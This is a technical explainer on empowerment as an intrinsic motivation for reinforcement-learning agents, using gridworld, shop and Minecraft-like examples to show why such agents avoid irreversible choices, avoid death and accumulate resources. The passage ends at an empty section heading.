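# Why agents that maximise empowerment hoard options and avoid commitment

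## What is empowerment, and how does an agent act on it?

Empowerment is an information-theoretic measure of how much an agent can affect what it will later perceive. It is high when the agent can reach many different outcomes, and zero when nothing the agent does makes a perceptible difference. Researchers introduced it in 2005 as a substitute for a goal. An agent with no task can still seek positions where its empowerment is high.

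Agents that maximise empowerment move to a position from which they could do almost anything, then stay there without acting. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated ant-like robot to maximise its empowerment in a closed arena. It walked to the central region and stayed there. They trained a robot gripper in the same way, in a play area with three cubes. The gripper moved behind the cubes, where it could easily have knocked them in any direction, and stayed there. A second set of policies, which the researchers trained to exert control instead of seeking positions that allow it, did scatter the cubes.

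### The setting

Most of the pattern follows from the definition of empowerment, which uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (Schneider, Krug and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard setup. The environment has a set of states, and in each state the agent picks an action. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state for every combination of state and action. A reward is a number the agent receives on reaching a state, and a policy is a rule, possibly random, for picking actions. The agent looks for the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards, where each reward is multiplied by a discount factor between 0 and 1 once for every step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 percent of its original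 value.

Empowerment replaces the reward that a human designer would normally write, and anyone who knows the transition probabilities and the agent's sensors can compute it.

### The definition

The capacity of a noisy telephone line is the largest amount of information, in bits, that a sender can reliably get through it. Empowerment applies the same idea to an agent. The agent's actions are the message, the environment is the line, and the agent's later sensor reading is what comes out.

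Mutual information makes this exact. It is the average amount by which seeing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose an agent picks its next few actions at random and afterwards looks only at where it has ended up. The mutual information between actions and outcome is the number of bits that the outcome reveals about the actions. This number depends on how often the agent picks each action sequence, and the capacity is the highest value that any choice of frequencies can produce. For a horizon of n steps, the empowerment of a state s is therefore

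Eₙ(s) = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ ; Sₙ | s),

where A₁ to Aₙ are the actions, Sₙ is the state that the agent perceives after the last of them, I is mutual information, and the maximum runs over all probability distributions on action sequences. Because of that maximum, the result belongs to the state and not to the agent's conduct. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, stress that the distribution which attains the capacity differs from the one that governs what an empowerment-driven agent actually does. The agent works out how it could affect the world and need not carry any of it out.

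In a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. Mutual information equals H(S) − H(S | A), where H(S) is the entropy, or uncertainty in bits, of the outcome before the actions are known, and H(S | A) is the entropy that remains once they are known. If every action sequence has exactly one outcome, the second term is zero. The first is largest when all reachable outcomes are equally likely, and then it equals the base-2 logarithm of their number.

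In a simple example, an agent on an open grid can move north, south, east or west, or stay put at each step. Over two steps it has 5 × 5 = 25 action sequences, but many of them end in the same cell, such as moving north then south and staying put twice. From the middle of the grid, the 25 sequences lead to 13 different cells, so the two-step empowerment is log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits. From a corner, where walls block half of the moves, they lead to only 6 cells, so the empowerment is 2.58 bits.

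| Horizon | Middle of the grid | Beside a wall | In a corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 5 cells, 2.32 bits | 4 cells, 2.00 bits | 3 cells, 1.58 bits |
| 2 steps | 13 cells, 3.70 bits | 9 cells, 3.17 bits | 6 cells, 2.58 bits |
| 3 steps | 25 cells, 4.64 bits | 16 cells, 4.00 bits | 10 cells, 3.32 bits |

The grid also shows the effect of taking the maximum. An agent in the middle that picks among the 25 sequences with equal frequency returns to its starting cell five times in 25 but reaches the cell two steps due north only once. The mutual information is then 3.54 bits. Favouring the sequences that lead to rarer cells, until all 13 cells are reached equally often, raises it to its maximum of 3.70 bits.

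Mazes work the same way. Salge and colleagues reproduce a map of a ten-by-ten maze in which five-step empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits in the worst cell, from which the agent can reach 11 cells, to 5.52 bits in the best, from which it can reach 46.

The horizon matters a good deal. At one step, an agent in a closet whose walls stand one cell away scores as well as an agent in an open field. At very long horizons the differences vanish again. In an open ten-by-ten room, 18 steps suffice to get from any cell to any other, so from there on every cell scores log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits and the agent has no reason to prefer one to another. Schneider and colleagues found a mostly flat map of this kind at 32 steps in their own gridworld. Their remedy is to add up the empowerment values for many horizons, with smaller weights on the longer ones. (Those weights are separate from the discount factor on rewards.)

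### Noise, sensors and the choice of variables

Randomness that the agent cannot influence adds nothing to its empowerment. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains this using the two entropy terms. The first measures the diversity of the next states, and the second measures their unpredictability once the action is known. Suppose the grid also contains a coin that the agent can see and that flips itself at every step. Starting from the middle, the agent has 26 possible outcomes after two steps instead of 13, so the first term rises from 3.70 to 4.70 bits. But the second term rises from zero to one bit, because knowing the actions doesn't help predict how the coin will land. The difference is still 3.70 bits. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) write in *Keep Your Options Open* that empowerment measures only information that the agent itself could inject into the world.

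Noise that interferes with the agent's own actions reduces its empowerment. Two reliable buttons, each with its own effect, give the agent one bit of empowerment. If each button produces the other's effect one time in ten, empowerment falls to 0.53 bits.

Empowerment also depends on what the agent can sense. Salge and colleagues describe an experiment with a box in the middle of a grid. When the agent can push the box but cannot sense it, five-step empowerment is the same across the grid. When the agent can also sense the box's position, empowerment is higher near the box, because two routes to the same cell may leave the box in different places and the agent can tell the results apart. This happens even though the agent's actions affect the world no more than before. If the box is too heavy to push, it blocks the agent's way and lowers empowerment nearby by the same amount whether or not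 the agent can sense it.

Empowerment stops being a useful measure when an agent senses too much. An agent that remembers every action it has taken can tell all 25 two-step sequences apart, so on the open grid it scores 4.64 bits in both the corner and the middle. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which all positions look alike to an agent that perceives everything and can do everything.

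The designer chooses which variables empowerment covers, and this choice can determine what the agent does. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues ran the ant-like robot twice in an arena with a ball. When empowerment covered all 42 variables of the scene, including the robot's joint angles, the robot went to the centre. When it covered only the ball's position, the robot went to stand by the ball. In a survival game, the same researchers counted only the contents of the agent's inventory. They deliberately left out health and hunger, because full control over health includes being able to lower it. Empowerment is often described as independent of any task, which is true of the formula but much less true of an agent set up to maximise it.

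How an agent acts on empowerment also depends on its beliefs. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, which uses the true transition probabilities, from subjective empowerment, which uses the agent's beliefs about them. An agent can act only on subjective empowerment, so if it wrongly believes that a door is locked, it does not count the rooms behind the door.

### Sequences and policies, potential and effective

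The definition above is open-loop, meaning the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance and observes only the final result. In closed-loop versions, later actions can depend on what the agent has seen along the way. Suppose one button leads to the left-hand room and another to the right-hand room, and a random signal, visible after the first step, determines which is which. At the end, the agent perceives only which room it is in. Any sequence fixed in advance is equally likely to end in either room, so open-loop empowerment is zero. A policy that reads the signal before choosing a button can guarantee either room, so closed-loop empowerment is one bit.

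*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) defines a closed-loop version of empowerment over the whole path of states. It uses directed information, a relative of mutual information for channels with feedback. Closed-loop empowerment is never lower than open-loop empowerment, and the two are equal in a deterministic world, where the agent can foresee everything it would have reacted to. Most early work used the open-loop version because it is far easier to compute, and Salge and colleagues expected the difference to be small in most scenarios. But learned agents usually react to what they see, and recent work has moved to closed-loop policies.

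The distinction that matters most for the idle robot is between potential and effective empowerment. Philippe Capdepuy drew it in a 2011 doctoral thesis, and Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, rebuilt it for learned policies. Their starting point is a family of policies, or skills, each with its own label. Effective empowerment is the mutual information between the label and the state that the agent later reaches, when it picks the labels at random. This is the control that one given set of behaviours really exerts. Potential empowerment is the highest effective empowerment that any set of behaviours could achieve from the same starting state. (In their version "later" means a random stopping time set by the discount factor, which thereby takes over the role of the horizon.)

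They use two hikers on a mountain to illustrate the difference between being in control and exerting it. One hiker climbs to the peak, from which trails run down on every side, and is in control while staying there. The other starts at the peak and exerts control by walking down one trail or another.

In the grid, any agent standing in the middle has a potential empowerment of 3.70 bits at two steps, even one that always picks "stay". That agent's effective empowerment is zero, because its behaviour never varies and its position therefore carries no information about its choices. An agent that visits the 13 cells equally often has 3.70 bits of both. "Empowerment" without qualification means the potential kind, which is the original measure, and it does not distinguish between these two agents when both stand in the middle.

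### Acting on the measure

To act on empowerment, an agent has to compare the states it can reach, which requires a model of the environment and a separate empowerment value for each state. Chen and Prokopenko (2025) point out in *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* that a general value that covers all states of the world together cannot guide a choice between them.

Under the simplest rule, the agent computes the empowerment of the state that would follow each available action, and takes the action with the highest expected empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues tried this in 2008 on a standard problem from control engineering, a pole hinged to the top of a cart. At each step the agent could push the cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons. They computed empowerment over all 1,024 possible sequences of ten pushes, with only the final angle of the pole as the sensor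 reading. The agent balanced the pole without being told to, because an upright pole can still end up at many different angles, while a pole that has tipped too far will fall whatever the cart does.

A pole leaning to one side while swinging back towards the vertical had up to 0.07 bits more empowerment than an upright pole. But the agent could not push the pole into those states, let alone hold it there, so it settled on keeping the pole upright.

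Climbing one step at a time has the usual weakness of hill-climbing, which is that it gets stuck on the nearest peak. The other common method treats empowerment as a reward and maximises its discounted sum:

maximise the expected value of E(s₀) + γE(s₁) + γ²E(s₂) + …,

where γ is the discount factor and s₀, s₁, s₂ are the successive states. Both papers led by Ji use this objective, and Schneider and colleagues likewise feed empowerment as a reward into ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms. An agent of this kind will cross a valley if the far side is high enough. Say it stands on a state worth 3 bits, next to one worth 2, beyond which lies one worth 4. The climbing agent never leaves. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying earns 3 bits a step from the next step on, for a discounted total of 30, while crossing earns 2 once and then 4 a step, for a total of 38. Crossing pays whenever the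 discount factor exceeds one half.

A gridworld in *The Geometry of Empowerment* shows such an agent at work. It starts at the bottom of a hallway, and at the top lies a key that opens parts of the grid it cannot otherwise enter. It fetches the key, carries it to the middle of the room, and remains there. (Why empowerment favours picking up keys and other resources is a subject of its own.)

The agent stops because of its objective, not an accident of training. Under the discounted sum, the reward at each step is the empowerment of the agent's current state, so no policy can get more reward per step than the highest empowerment among the states within reach. If the agent is already in that highest state and has an action that keeps it there, staying is optimal at any discount factor. The sum includes no extra reward for going down one of the trails. As Salge and colleagues observe when comparing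 empowerment with measures of curiosity, the agent also has no reason to look around, because an agent with high empowerment is perfectly well off even if it knows little about its environment.

### Why anyone would want such an agent

In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv complained that utility functions, the formulas that tell an artificial agent which outcomes are better, had to be designed and tweaked case by case. They originally wanted one function that would apply to any agent with any body. In their 2008 paper, they looked for it in what very different goods have in common. More sugar around a bacterium gives it more time and more places to go. Higher rank gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more opportunities. In board games such as Othello, players do well by preferring positions with more mobility, meaning more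 legal moves. Empowerment generalises mobility to noisy worlds and agents with limited senses.

The argument is that an agent with no goal, but which may be given one at any moment, should wait in a state from which it can reach many outcomes. In the paper's phrase, this lets the agent "keep its options open". The paper supports this with an asymmetry in the cart experiment. If someone suddenly wants the pole to fall to the right, an agent that has kept it upright can let it fall that way at once, whereas an agent whose pole is already lying on the right cannot easily raise it if someone wants it upright.

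The paper also presents this example as a counterexample. If the task was to drop the pole to the right, an agent that maximises empowerment will balance it instead. More generally, Salge and colleagues write that the agent will not seek out the state someone wants if that state is not highly empowered. The rationale for maximising empowerment covers the time before the agent has a goal, but not how it should act once it has one.

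The claim that an empowered agent is "prepared for any goal" before it has one was for years a conjecture supported by examples. Ji and colleagues have now proved part of it. Suppose a world has finitely many states, the eventual reward is drawn at random with no state favoured in advance, and the agent may then pick whichever of its skills suits that reward best. The average return of that best skill is at least about half the mutual information between skills and outcomes (measured with natural logarithms instead of in bits), so more empowerment raises the guaranteed minimum for the average return.

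Higher empowerment does not guarantee a better position, however. In one example, one state leads reliably to either of two outcomes, and another leads less reliably to any of three. The first state has higher empowerment, but the second prepares the agent better for a random reward. Empowerment offers no guarantee at all in continuous worlds, where an agent can have an unlimited number of distinguishable outcomes so close together that a smoothly varying reward is nearly the same for all of them. The guarantee also fails in finite worlds when some states are more likely to matter than others, because the agent may control only the states that are less likely to matter.

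## Why does the objective penalise irreversible choices?

An irreversible choice permanently prevents the agent from reaching some state it could have reached before. Agents that maximise empowerment tend to avoid such choices because most of these choices reduce the number of outcomes the agent can bring about, which lowers its empowerment at every later step.

### The hub and the seven rooms

In a small example, an agent stands in a hub with seven doors, each leading to a different room. At each step, it can stay in the hub or enter a room. The doors lock behind it, so it can never leave a room once it has entered. The world is deterministic, and the agent can tell all eight places apart.

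The agent can end up in any of eight places from the hub, so the hub's empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Once the agent enters a room, it can only stay there, so the room's empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. A longer horizon changes neither value, because extra steps don't let the agent reach any more places.

Suppose the agent treats empowerment as a reward and maximises its discounted sum, with a discount factor of 0.95. If it stays in the hub for ever, it collects 3 bits at every step, and the total is

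3 + 0.95 × 3 + 0.95² × 3 + … = 3 / (1 − 0.95) = 60 bits.

If it enters a room at once, it collects 3 bits for its starting position and nothing afterwards. A single commitment therefore costs it 57 bits. (These totals are scores. They add up the same 3 bits again and again, and do not measure an amount of information.)

Waiting does not reduce the empowerment the agent would lose by entering a room. After a hundred steps in the hub, the comparison is still 60 bits against 3, so the agent never enters. The contents of the rooms don't affect the calculation either. A large enough task reward in one of them could outweigh the 57-bit loss, but an agent that maximises only empowerment has no reason to enter.

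With a discount factor of γ, the penalty is 3γ / (1 − γ) bits, which is 3 bits at γ = 0.5 and 297 bits at γ = 0.99. An agent that gives more weight to the future is therefore more reluctant to commit.

Unlocking the doors removes nearly all of this loss. With a one-step horizon, an agent in an unlocked room can stay or go back, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment, so it loses 0.95 × (3 − 1) = 1.9 bits on a one-step visit. With a two-step horizon it loses nothing, because it can get from any room to any of the eight places in two steps. If the room is locked, it loses 57 bits at either horizon.

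### One-way doors that the agent takes

The objective does not penalise irreversibility in itself. Empowerment measures how many outcomes the agent can reach, and the formula has no term for whether the agent can undo an action. An irreversible action can therefore raise empowerment if it leads to a state from which the agent can reach more outcomes.

Suppose we add an eighth door to the hub, which also locks behind the agent but opens into a hall with 16 positions. The agent can move between any two of these positions in one step, so its empowerment in the hall is log₂ 16 = 4 bits. With a one-step horizon, the hub now has nine outcomes (staying, seven rooms and the hall's entrance), or log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits. The agent therefore goes through the door at once, although it can never come back.

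With a two-step horizon, the result reverses and the agent stays in the hub. Two steps are enough to go through the door and reach any position in the hall, so the hub now has 24 outcomes: itself, the seven rooms and all 16 hall positions. That is 4.58 bits, which is more than the hall offers.

| Setting | Hub | Beyond the door | Total for staying | Total for entering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven rooms, any horizon | 3 bits | 0 bits | 60 bits | 3 bits |
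| Hall added, one-step horizon | 3.17 bits | 4 bits | 63.4 bits | 79.2 bits |
| Hall added, two steps or more | 4.58 bits | 4 bits | 91.7 bits | 80.6 bits |

Whether an agent avoids a one-way step depends on how it uses empowerment to choose actions. An agent that compares only the next states avoids the step if its empowerment would be lower afterwards. An agent that maximises the discounted sum of empowerment avoids the step if the best total it could achieve after taking it is smaller than the best total it could achieve without taking it.

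In a deterministic world where the agent can always stay put, a one-way step can raise empowerment only by bringing new outcomes inside the horizon. If the horizon already covers everything, the step adds no outcomes, because the agent could count every place beyond the door before it went through, along with the places the door will cut off. Every irreversible choice then lowers empowerment, some far more than others. At the longer horizon, the agent loses 0.58 bits a step by entering the hall and 4.58 by entering a room.

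Outcomes must also be under the agent's control to count towards empowerment. If a random mechanism decided which of the seven rooms the agent landed in, whichever door it picked, the agent would control only whether it left the hub, which is 1 bit of empowerment. Entering a room would still cut off seven of the eight places, but the penalty would fall from 57 bits to 19.

### Death and breakdown

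A locked room is an absorbing state, one that no action can leave. All actions there have the same result, so empowerment is zero. Death is also an absorbing state. In their survey, Salge and colleagues treat vanishing empowerment as equivalent to the agent's death and conclude that maximising empowerment produces a natural drive for "death aversion", so the objective doesn't need a separate term for self-preservation.

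However, this kind of self-preservation does not distinguish death from permanent confinement. If one of the seven rooms in the example were a fatal drop, the numbers would stay the same. The agent would lose 57 bits by falling, just as it would by walking into a comfortable room it could not leave. An agent already in a locked room has no empowerment left, so it would lose none by dying.

The penalty also applies once a fatal event becomes unavoidable, which can be well before it happens. In the cart experiment by Klyubin and colleagues, empowerment dropped abruptly to zero at the angle past which the pole was bound to fall. An agent that avoids low empowerment therefore keeps away from the point of no return.

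Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, describe death as the extreme case of two things that vary by degree. One is how much time and energy it would take to undo a change. Anyone can put the lid back on a glass jar, but not reassemble a broken one. The other is how narrow a range of futures the agent has left. They argue that an empowered agent should avoid any course of action likely to narrow its options, of which terminal states are only the extreme.

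Breakdown can be gradual too. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent whose actions become less reliable as its energy runs down. In the hub, suppose that a tired agent misses its chosen place one time in five and then lands in any of the other seven with equal chance. Its one-step empowerment falls from 3 bits to 1.72, even though it can still end up in any of the eight places, so it has a reason to recharge long before it stops working. The paper predicts a cycle of foraging, acting and returning to base, but bases this on the formula rather than an experiment.

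All of this depends on how the designer models death. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization (2025)* makes this point against related agents that maximise the variety of their own future paths and supposedly stay alive for that reason. Their designers model death as a state that permanently has no variety. But a decaying body increases the disorder of the whole system, so these agents ought to find death attractive unless someone first defines the boundary between agent and environment. Empowerment partly avoids this objection, because disorder that the agent cannot influence does not increase its empowerment. Someone still has to specify which variables are the agent's actions, and that those actions stop having effects when the agent dies.

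### Lava and bridges

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, put such an agent in danger. They built a small three-dimensional world of blocks, modelled on Minecraft. The agent could walk, climb one block at a time, carry a single block, put it down or destroy it. It had twelve actions per turn, including doing nothing.

The agent chose its actions by the same one-step rule as in the cart experiment. To score the state that would follow each action, it simulated 1,000 random sequences of 15 further actions and counted how many different locations it ended up in. It had an exact model of the world, and the count was based only on its own location.

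The same controller first ran three different bodies in a world without lava, and the results illustrate when the objective penalises one-way steps. An agent that could not climb usually stayed where it was, because it could never get back up after digging down. An agent that could fly dug down through the earth and destroyed the blocks it removed. This destruction was permanent, since no action in this world creates a block, but it carried no penalty because blocks only got in the agent's way and their existence was not among the outcomes it counted. The standard climbing agent also dug, and used the blocks to build staircases.

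The agent that could not climb included the places below in its empowerment estimate, since it could dig down to them, but in practice it would only ever move among the nine locations on the top level. Salge and colleagues mention an alternative by Kim and Polani, "sustainable empowerment", which counts only the states from which the agent could return. Under that rule, the locked rooms would no longer count, so the hub would be worth 0 bits, the same as a room, and there would be no penalty for committing.

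In the lava experiments, any agent next to a lava block died, and from then on its commands to move had no effect. There was no other penalty. One world was five blocks by six by five, split by a stream of lava. The agent started on the smaller side. It usually picked up an earth block one space away from the stream, placed it over the lava and crossed to the larger side. It never touched the lava, and it usually left in place the blocks that kept the lava from spreading.

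The agent built a bridge without planning to reach the other side. It simulated 15 steps to score each state, but it compared only the states one step away, and did not look for a good place further off and work out a route to it. Picking up a block increased the number of locations it could reach, and so did putting the block down over the stream.

In a third experiment, lava started above ground level and spread every five turns. At first the agent mostly ignored it, because the lava cut off very few locations. The number of locations the agent could reach began to fall around turn 10, and it then responded in one of three ways, depending on how it had already rearranged the blocks. Most often it placed a block at the level of the lava and stood on it. In other runs it dug a hole, covered the top and tunnelled, or it stopped the flow with a dam and a trench. In the tunnels, removing a ceiling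 block would have let the lava in. That action scored zero, and the agent never took it. In about 50 trials, no agent died.

This is good evidence that survival can follow from the measure without a separate instruction, but weaker evidence about how safe such an agent would be elsewhere, since the worlds were tiny and deterministic and the agent could simulate them perfectly. The researchers accept that an agent trained with a large penalty for touching lava would probably avoid it too, but they point out that the penalty would give it no reason to dig tunnels or connect islands.

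### Losses the measure misses

The objective penalises a loss only if it lowers the agent's own count of reachable outcomes, and the horizon is one limit on what that count includes. Suppose a poison with no antidote paralyses the agent 20 steps after it drinks. An agent with the 15-step horizon used in the block world would rate drinking and not drinking equally, because it could still reach all the same outcomes within 15 steps. By the time the count started to fall, no action could restore it.

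Random sampling further limits how far ahead the agent can see. A location that only one random sequence in 10,000 reaches has about a one in ten chance of appearing among 1,000 samples, so the agent would probably not notice if it lost access to it. Salge and colleagues see this as an advantage because the agent reacts most strongly to threats that are close in space and time.

An agent that maximises the discounted sum can account for losses beyond the horizon, but it gives distant losses very little weight. At a discount factor of 0.95, permanently losing all 3 bits of the hub's empowerment, starting 100 steps from now, lowers the current total by only 0.36 bits. The agent would accept that loss to gain an extra half a bit of empowerment in the next step.

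A short horizon can also make a worthwhile effort look like a loss. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a predator that uses time and energy on a chase, which lowers its empowerment in the short term but raises it in the long term because the meal prolongs its life. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference (2026)* simulates agents that need food to keep up their energy, including an empowerment agent with a five-step horizon. That agent explored only its neighbourhood and did not systematically evaluate more distant alternatives.

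Even within the horizon, the agent counts outcomes without weighing their value. If one of the seven rooms held a cure for a disease and the other six were empty, each would add the same amount to the hub's empowerment. In the lava experiments, the count included only the agent's final location, so a spot next to the lava counted as reachable even if the agent would be dead when it got there. The agent avoided dying there because it could not have gone anywhere afterwards.

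Finally, because the agent acts on subjective empowerment, it misjudges which choices are safe when it is wrong about what it can reach. Suppose the rooms lock but the agent's model predicts that they open from the inside. With a two-step horizon, the agent calculates that visiting a room won't reduce its empowerment. The visit actually reduces it by 57 bits, and the agent detects the error only when it tries the door.

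An agent can also make the opposite mistake and wrongly believe that the doors lock. This does less harm at any one moment but can last longer, because the agent never enters a room and so never discovers its error. Salge and colleagues describe a similar problem with noise, in which an agent's model may predict random outcomes in a part of the world it hasn't explored, so the agent avoids the place as if it were truly unpredictable. Exploring it could raise the agent's empowerment in the long run, but the agent stays away because its current model gives the place a low empowerment estimate.

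## Why does it reward gathering resources?

Salge and colleagues open their survey by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. Most people would prefer to own one, even with no bottle to open, because it lets them do one more thing. Empowerment measures this advantage. A resource raises an agent's empowerment whenever it adds to the outcomes the agent can bring about, even if the agent never uses it.

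### What a coin is worth

Suppose an agent stands in a shop that sells apples, loaves and candles for one coin each. At each step it can buy one item or do nothing, and the shop gives no refunds. The outcome is the agent's final basket, including any coins it has kept. The world is deterministic, so empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different baskets the agent could end up with. Assume for now that the horizon is long enough for the agent to spend every coin.

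With one coin, the agent can end with the coin, an apple, a loaf or a candle. That makes four baskets, or 2 bits. With m coins, each coin either stays a coin or becomes one of the three goods, and only the totals matter, so the number of baskets is

C(m + 3, 3) = (m + 3)(m + 2)(m + 1) / 6.

| Coins | Baskets | Empowerment | Gain from the last coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 bits | – |
| 1 | 4 | 2.00 bits | 2.00 bits |
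| 2 | 10 | 3.32 bits | 1.32 bits |
| 3 | 20 | 4.32 bits | 1.00 bit |
| 4 | 35 | 5.13 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 7 | 120 | 6.91 bits | 0.51 bits |
| 100 | 176,851 | 17.43 bits | 0.04 bits |

Each extra coin adds less empowerment than the last, but the gain never reaches zero. Coin number k multiplies the number of baskets by (k + 3)/k, which is always more than 1, so at this horizon the agent always has a reason to gather another coin.

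How much a coin adds to an agent's empowerment depends on what the agent can buy with it. In an empty shop, an agent with 100 coins has only one possible outcome, so its empowerment is zero bits. If the agent has three coins and the shop sells three kinds of good, there are 20 possible baskets. Adding either a fourth kind of good or a fourth coin would raise that number to 35.

Spending lowers empowerment. If an agent with three coins buys an apple, it has two coins left and every basket it can still reach contains that apple. The number of reachable baskets falls from 20 to 10, which lowers empowerment by 1 bit at every later step. With a discount factor of 0.95, the loss adds up to 19 bits, so an agent that maximises only empowerment keeps its coins. The purchase limits the agent's later options as the locked room does, but on a smaller scale. If the shop gave full refunds and the horizon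 left time to use them, buying the apple would not reduce the agent's empowerment. A richer agent still loses empowerment with each purchase, but less of it, about 0.04 bits per step if it has 100 coins.

### What limits the hoard

Extra coins raise the agent's empowerment only up to the number of purchases it can make within its horizon. If it looks three steps ahead, it can foresee at most three purchases, so it has 20 possible baskets whether it owns three coins, seven or a hundred. An agent with seven coins could therefore spend four without lowering its empowerment. An agent with a longer horizon can foresee more purchases, so it has a use for a larger hoard.

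The horizon also determines whether the agent picks up coins. Suppose its purse is empty and three coins lie on the counter. Picking one up takes a step, and the agent can't put it back.

| Coins in the purse | Coins on the counter | Outcomes within 3 steps | Outcomes within 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 35 |
| 1 | 2 | 18 | 34 |
| 2 | 1 | 20 | 30 |
| 3 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The agent takes two coins and is indifferent to the third when its horizon is three steps, but it takes none when its horizon is six. Six steps are enough to pick up all three coins and spend them, so the agent's empowerment already includes everything it could do with the coins on the counter, and picking one up only rules out the outcomes in which it stays there. (If the agent could put coins back, it would have 35 outcomes in every row and no preference.) In a world as predictable as this, the objective rewards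 gathering resources only when the horizon is too short for the agent to both gather and use them. This is the case for most real resources, because finding them takes far longer than using them.

Physical limits also stop a hoard from growing. An agent whose purse holds four coins can't have more than 5.13 bits of empowerment. If a tenth of an agent's stock spoils at each step and it can collect two units per step, the stock levels off at 20 units, where spoilage equals collection.

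The risk of theft can make a smaller hoard better than a larger one. Suppose a fourth coin would attract a thief who has a fixed chance of permanently emptying the purse at each step. An agent that looks only at the next state compares a guaranteed 4.32 bits from three coins with 5.13 bits from four, multiplied by the chance of keeping them, so it takes the coin if the risk is below about 16 percent. An agent that maximises the discounted sum, with a discount factor of 0.95, counts the risk at every step and takes the coin only if the risk is below about 1 percent. Both figures are upper limits, because the risk also makes the outcomes of having four coins less reliable.

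The thief might be another agent that maximises its own empowerment. Salge and colleagues describe work by Capdepuy on agents that share an environment, where one agent can sometimes raise its empowerment only by lowering another's. If two agents have three coins each and one takes a coin from the other, the taker gains 0.81 bits of empowerment and the other loses 1 bit.

### Keys, boxes and bricks

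For a long time researchers could check such predictions only in very small worlds, because calculating empowerment exactly requires going through every action sequence, and five actions over 20 steps give about 95 trillion sequences. In *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Mohamed and Rezende (2015) replaced this enumeration with neural networks that worked directly from images. One network inferred a sequence of actions from the images before and after it. This works well only if the actions leave a recognisable trace, so the quality of the inferences gives a lower limit on the mutual information between actions and outcomes. In grid worlds with at most 400 states, the networks' maps of empowerment peaked in the same places as the exact ones.

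The agents looked five steps ahead and chose actions by comparing the next states. One world had a key and two rooms separated by a locked door. Empowerment was highest around the key until the agent picked it up, and then it was highest near the door. This fits the counting argument. Near the key, the agent can end up with or without it, and these outcomes look different in the picture. Once the agent has the key, it can reach more new outcomes at the door.

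The experiments also reproduced the earlier result with the pushable box. In a corridor and in a maze, the agent laid bricks to stop a flow of lava, much like the block-carrying agent in the lava world. In a simple physics simulation, an agent learned to avoid a predator that would have sent it to a random location.

These experiments show that a useful object attracts an agent that maximises empowerment. They provide little evidence about accumulation, since the agents looked only five steps ahead and the researchers studied what a key, a box or a brick made possible, not how much an agent would collect. Mohamed and Rezende also gave the network the whole image, so the key was part of the outcome the agent could control.

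### One policy to gather, others to spend

In the largest test so far, Ji and colleagues applied one method to the stationary ant-like robot, the stationary gripper and an agent in a survival game. The method trains two policies together.

One of them carries out skills and learns to raise their effective empowerment. It keeps one randomly drawn label until the episode ends, and a classifier guesses the label from the state in which the skill began and a later state. The skill policy earns more reward the more clearly the later state points to the right label. Suppose there are four equally likely labels. If each leads to its own result, the classifier can always identify the label, and the skills carry 2 bits. If two of the labels lead to the same result, the classifier can only guess between those two, and the skills carry 1.5 bits. (The real labels are points on a sphere, so there is no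 fixed number of them.)

The other policy, the seeking policy, learns to reach states from which many different skills would work. At each state it visits, the method draws eight labels and averages the skill policy's expected reward from there. In theory, this average is a lower limit on the state's empowerment, and the seeking policy receives it as its own reward. In the shop, an agent with three coins could carry out 20 distinguishable skills, one for each basket, while an agent with one coin could carry out only four. The seeking policy would therefore collect the coins before the skill policy began to shop.

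In each training episode, the seeking policy runs first and the skill policy takes over from the state it reaches. When Ji and colleagues instead trained the two policies separately, from the same starting states, the seeking policy no longer reliably reached the centre of the arena or the cubes, and it unlocked few achievements in the survival game.

| Environment | Outcomes counted | What the seeking policy does | What the skills do |
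|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, whole scene | 42 variables, including joint angles | Walks to the central region | Walk outwards in different directions |
| Arena, ball only | Position of the ball | Walks to the ball | Kick and dribble it in different directions |
| Gripper | Positions of three cubes | Moves behind the cubes | Knock them in different directions |
| Survival game | 12 entries of the inventory | Gathers materials, makes a table and tools | Craft, mine, plant, build and fight |

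Ji and colleagues describe the pattern in all four environments as one policy accruing empowerment and the skills spending it. The estimated empowerment rose while the seeking policy ran, and the skills then used the position or materials it had acquired. But "spending" means different things in these environments. The robot that leaves the centre of the arena uses up nothing, because it can walk back. The wood that goes into a table in the survival game is gone, as in the coin example.

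Ji and colleagues compared their robots with robots trained by two older methods for maximising empowerment, including the one from 2015. When the whole scene was counted, the robots trained by the older methods barely moved. In the gripper task, the gripper disturbed the cubes but did not stay near them. The comparison is somewhat rough, because neither older method had complete public code and Ji and colleagues had to write parts of both. They also gave the 2015 method a horizon of only 30 steps because its training was unstable.

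In one variant of the method, the classifier learned to distinguish the robot's skills by very small movements, so the estimated empowerment was high although the robot did almost nothing. The main version guards against this by adding random noise to the states the classifier sees, which hides differences too small to matter.

### Gathering in a survival game

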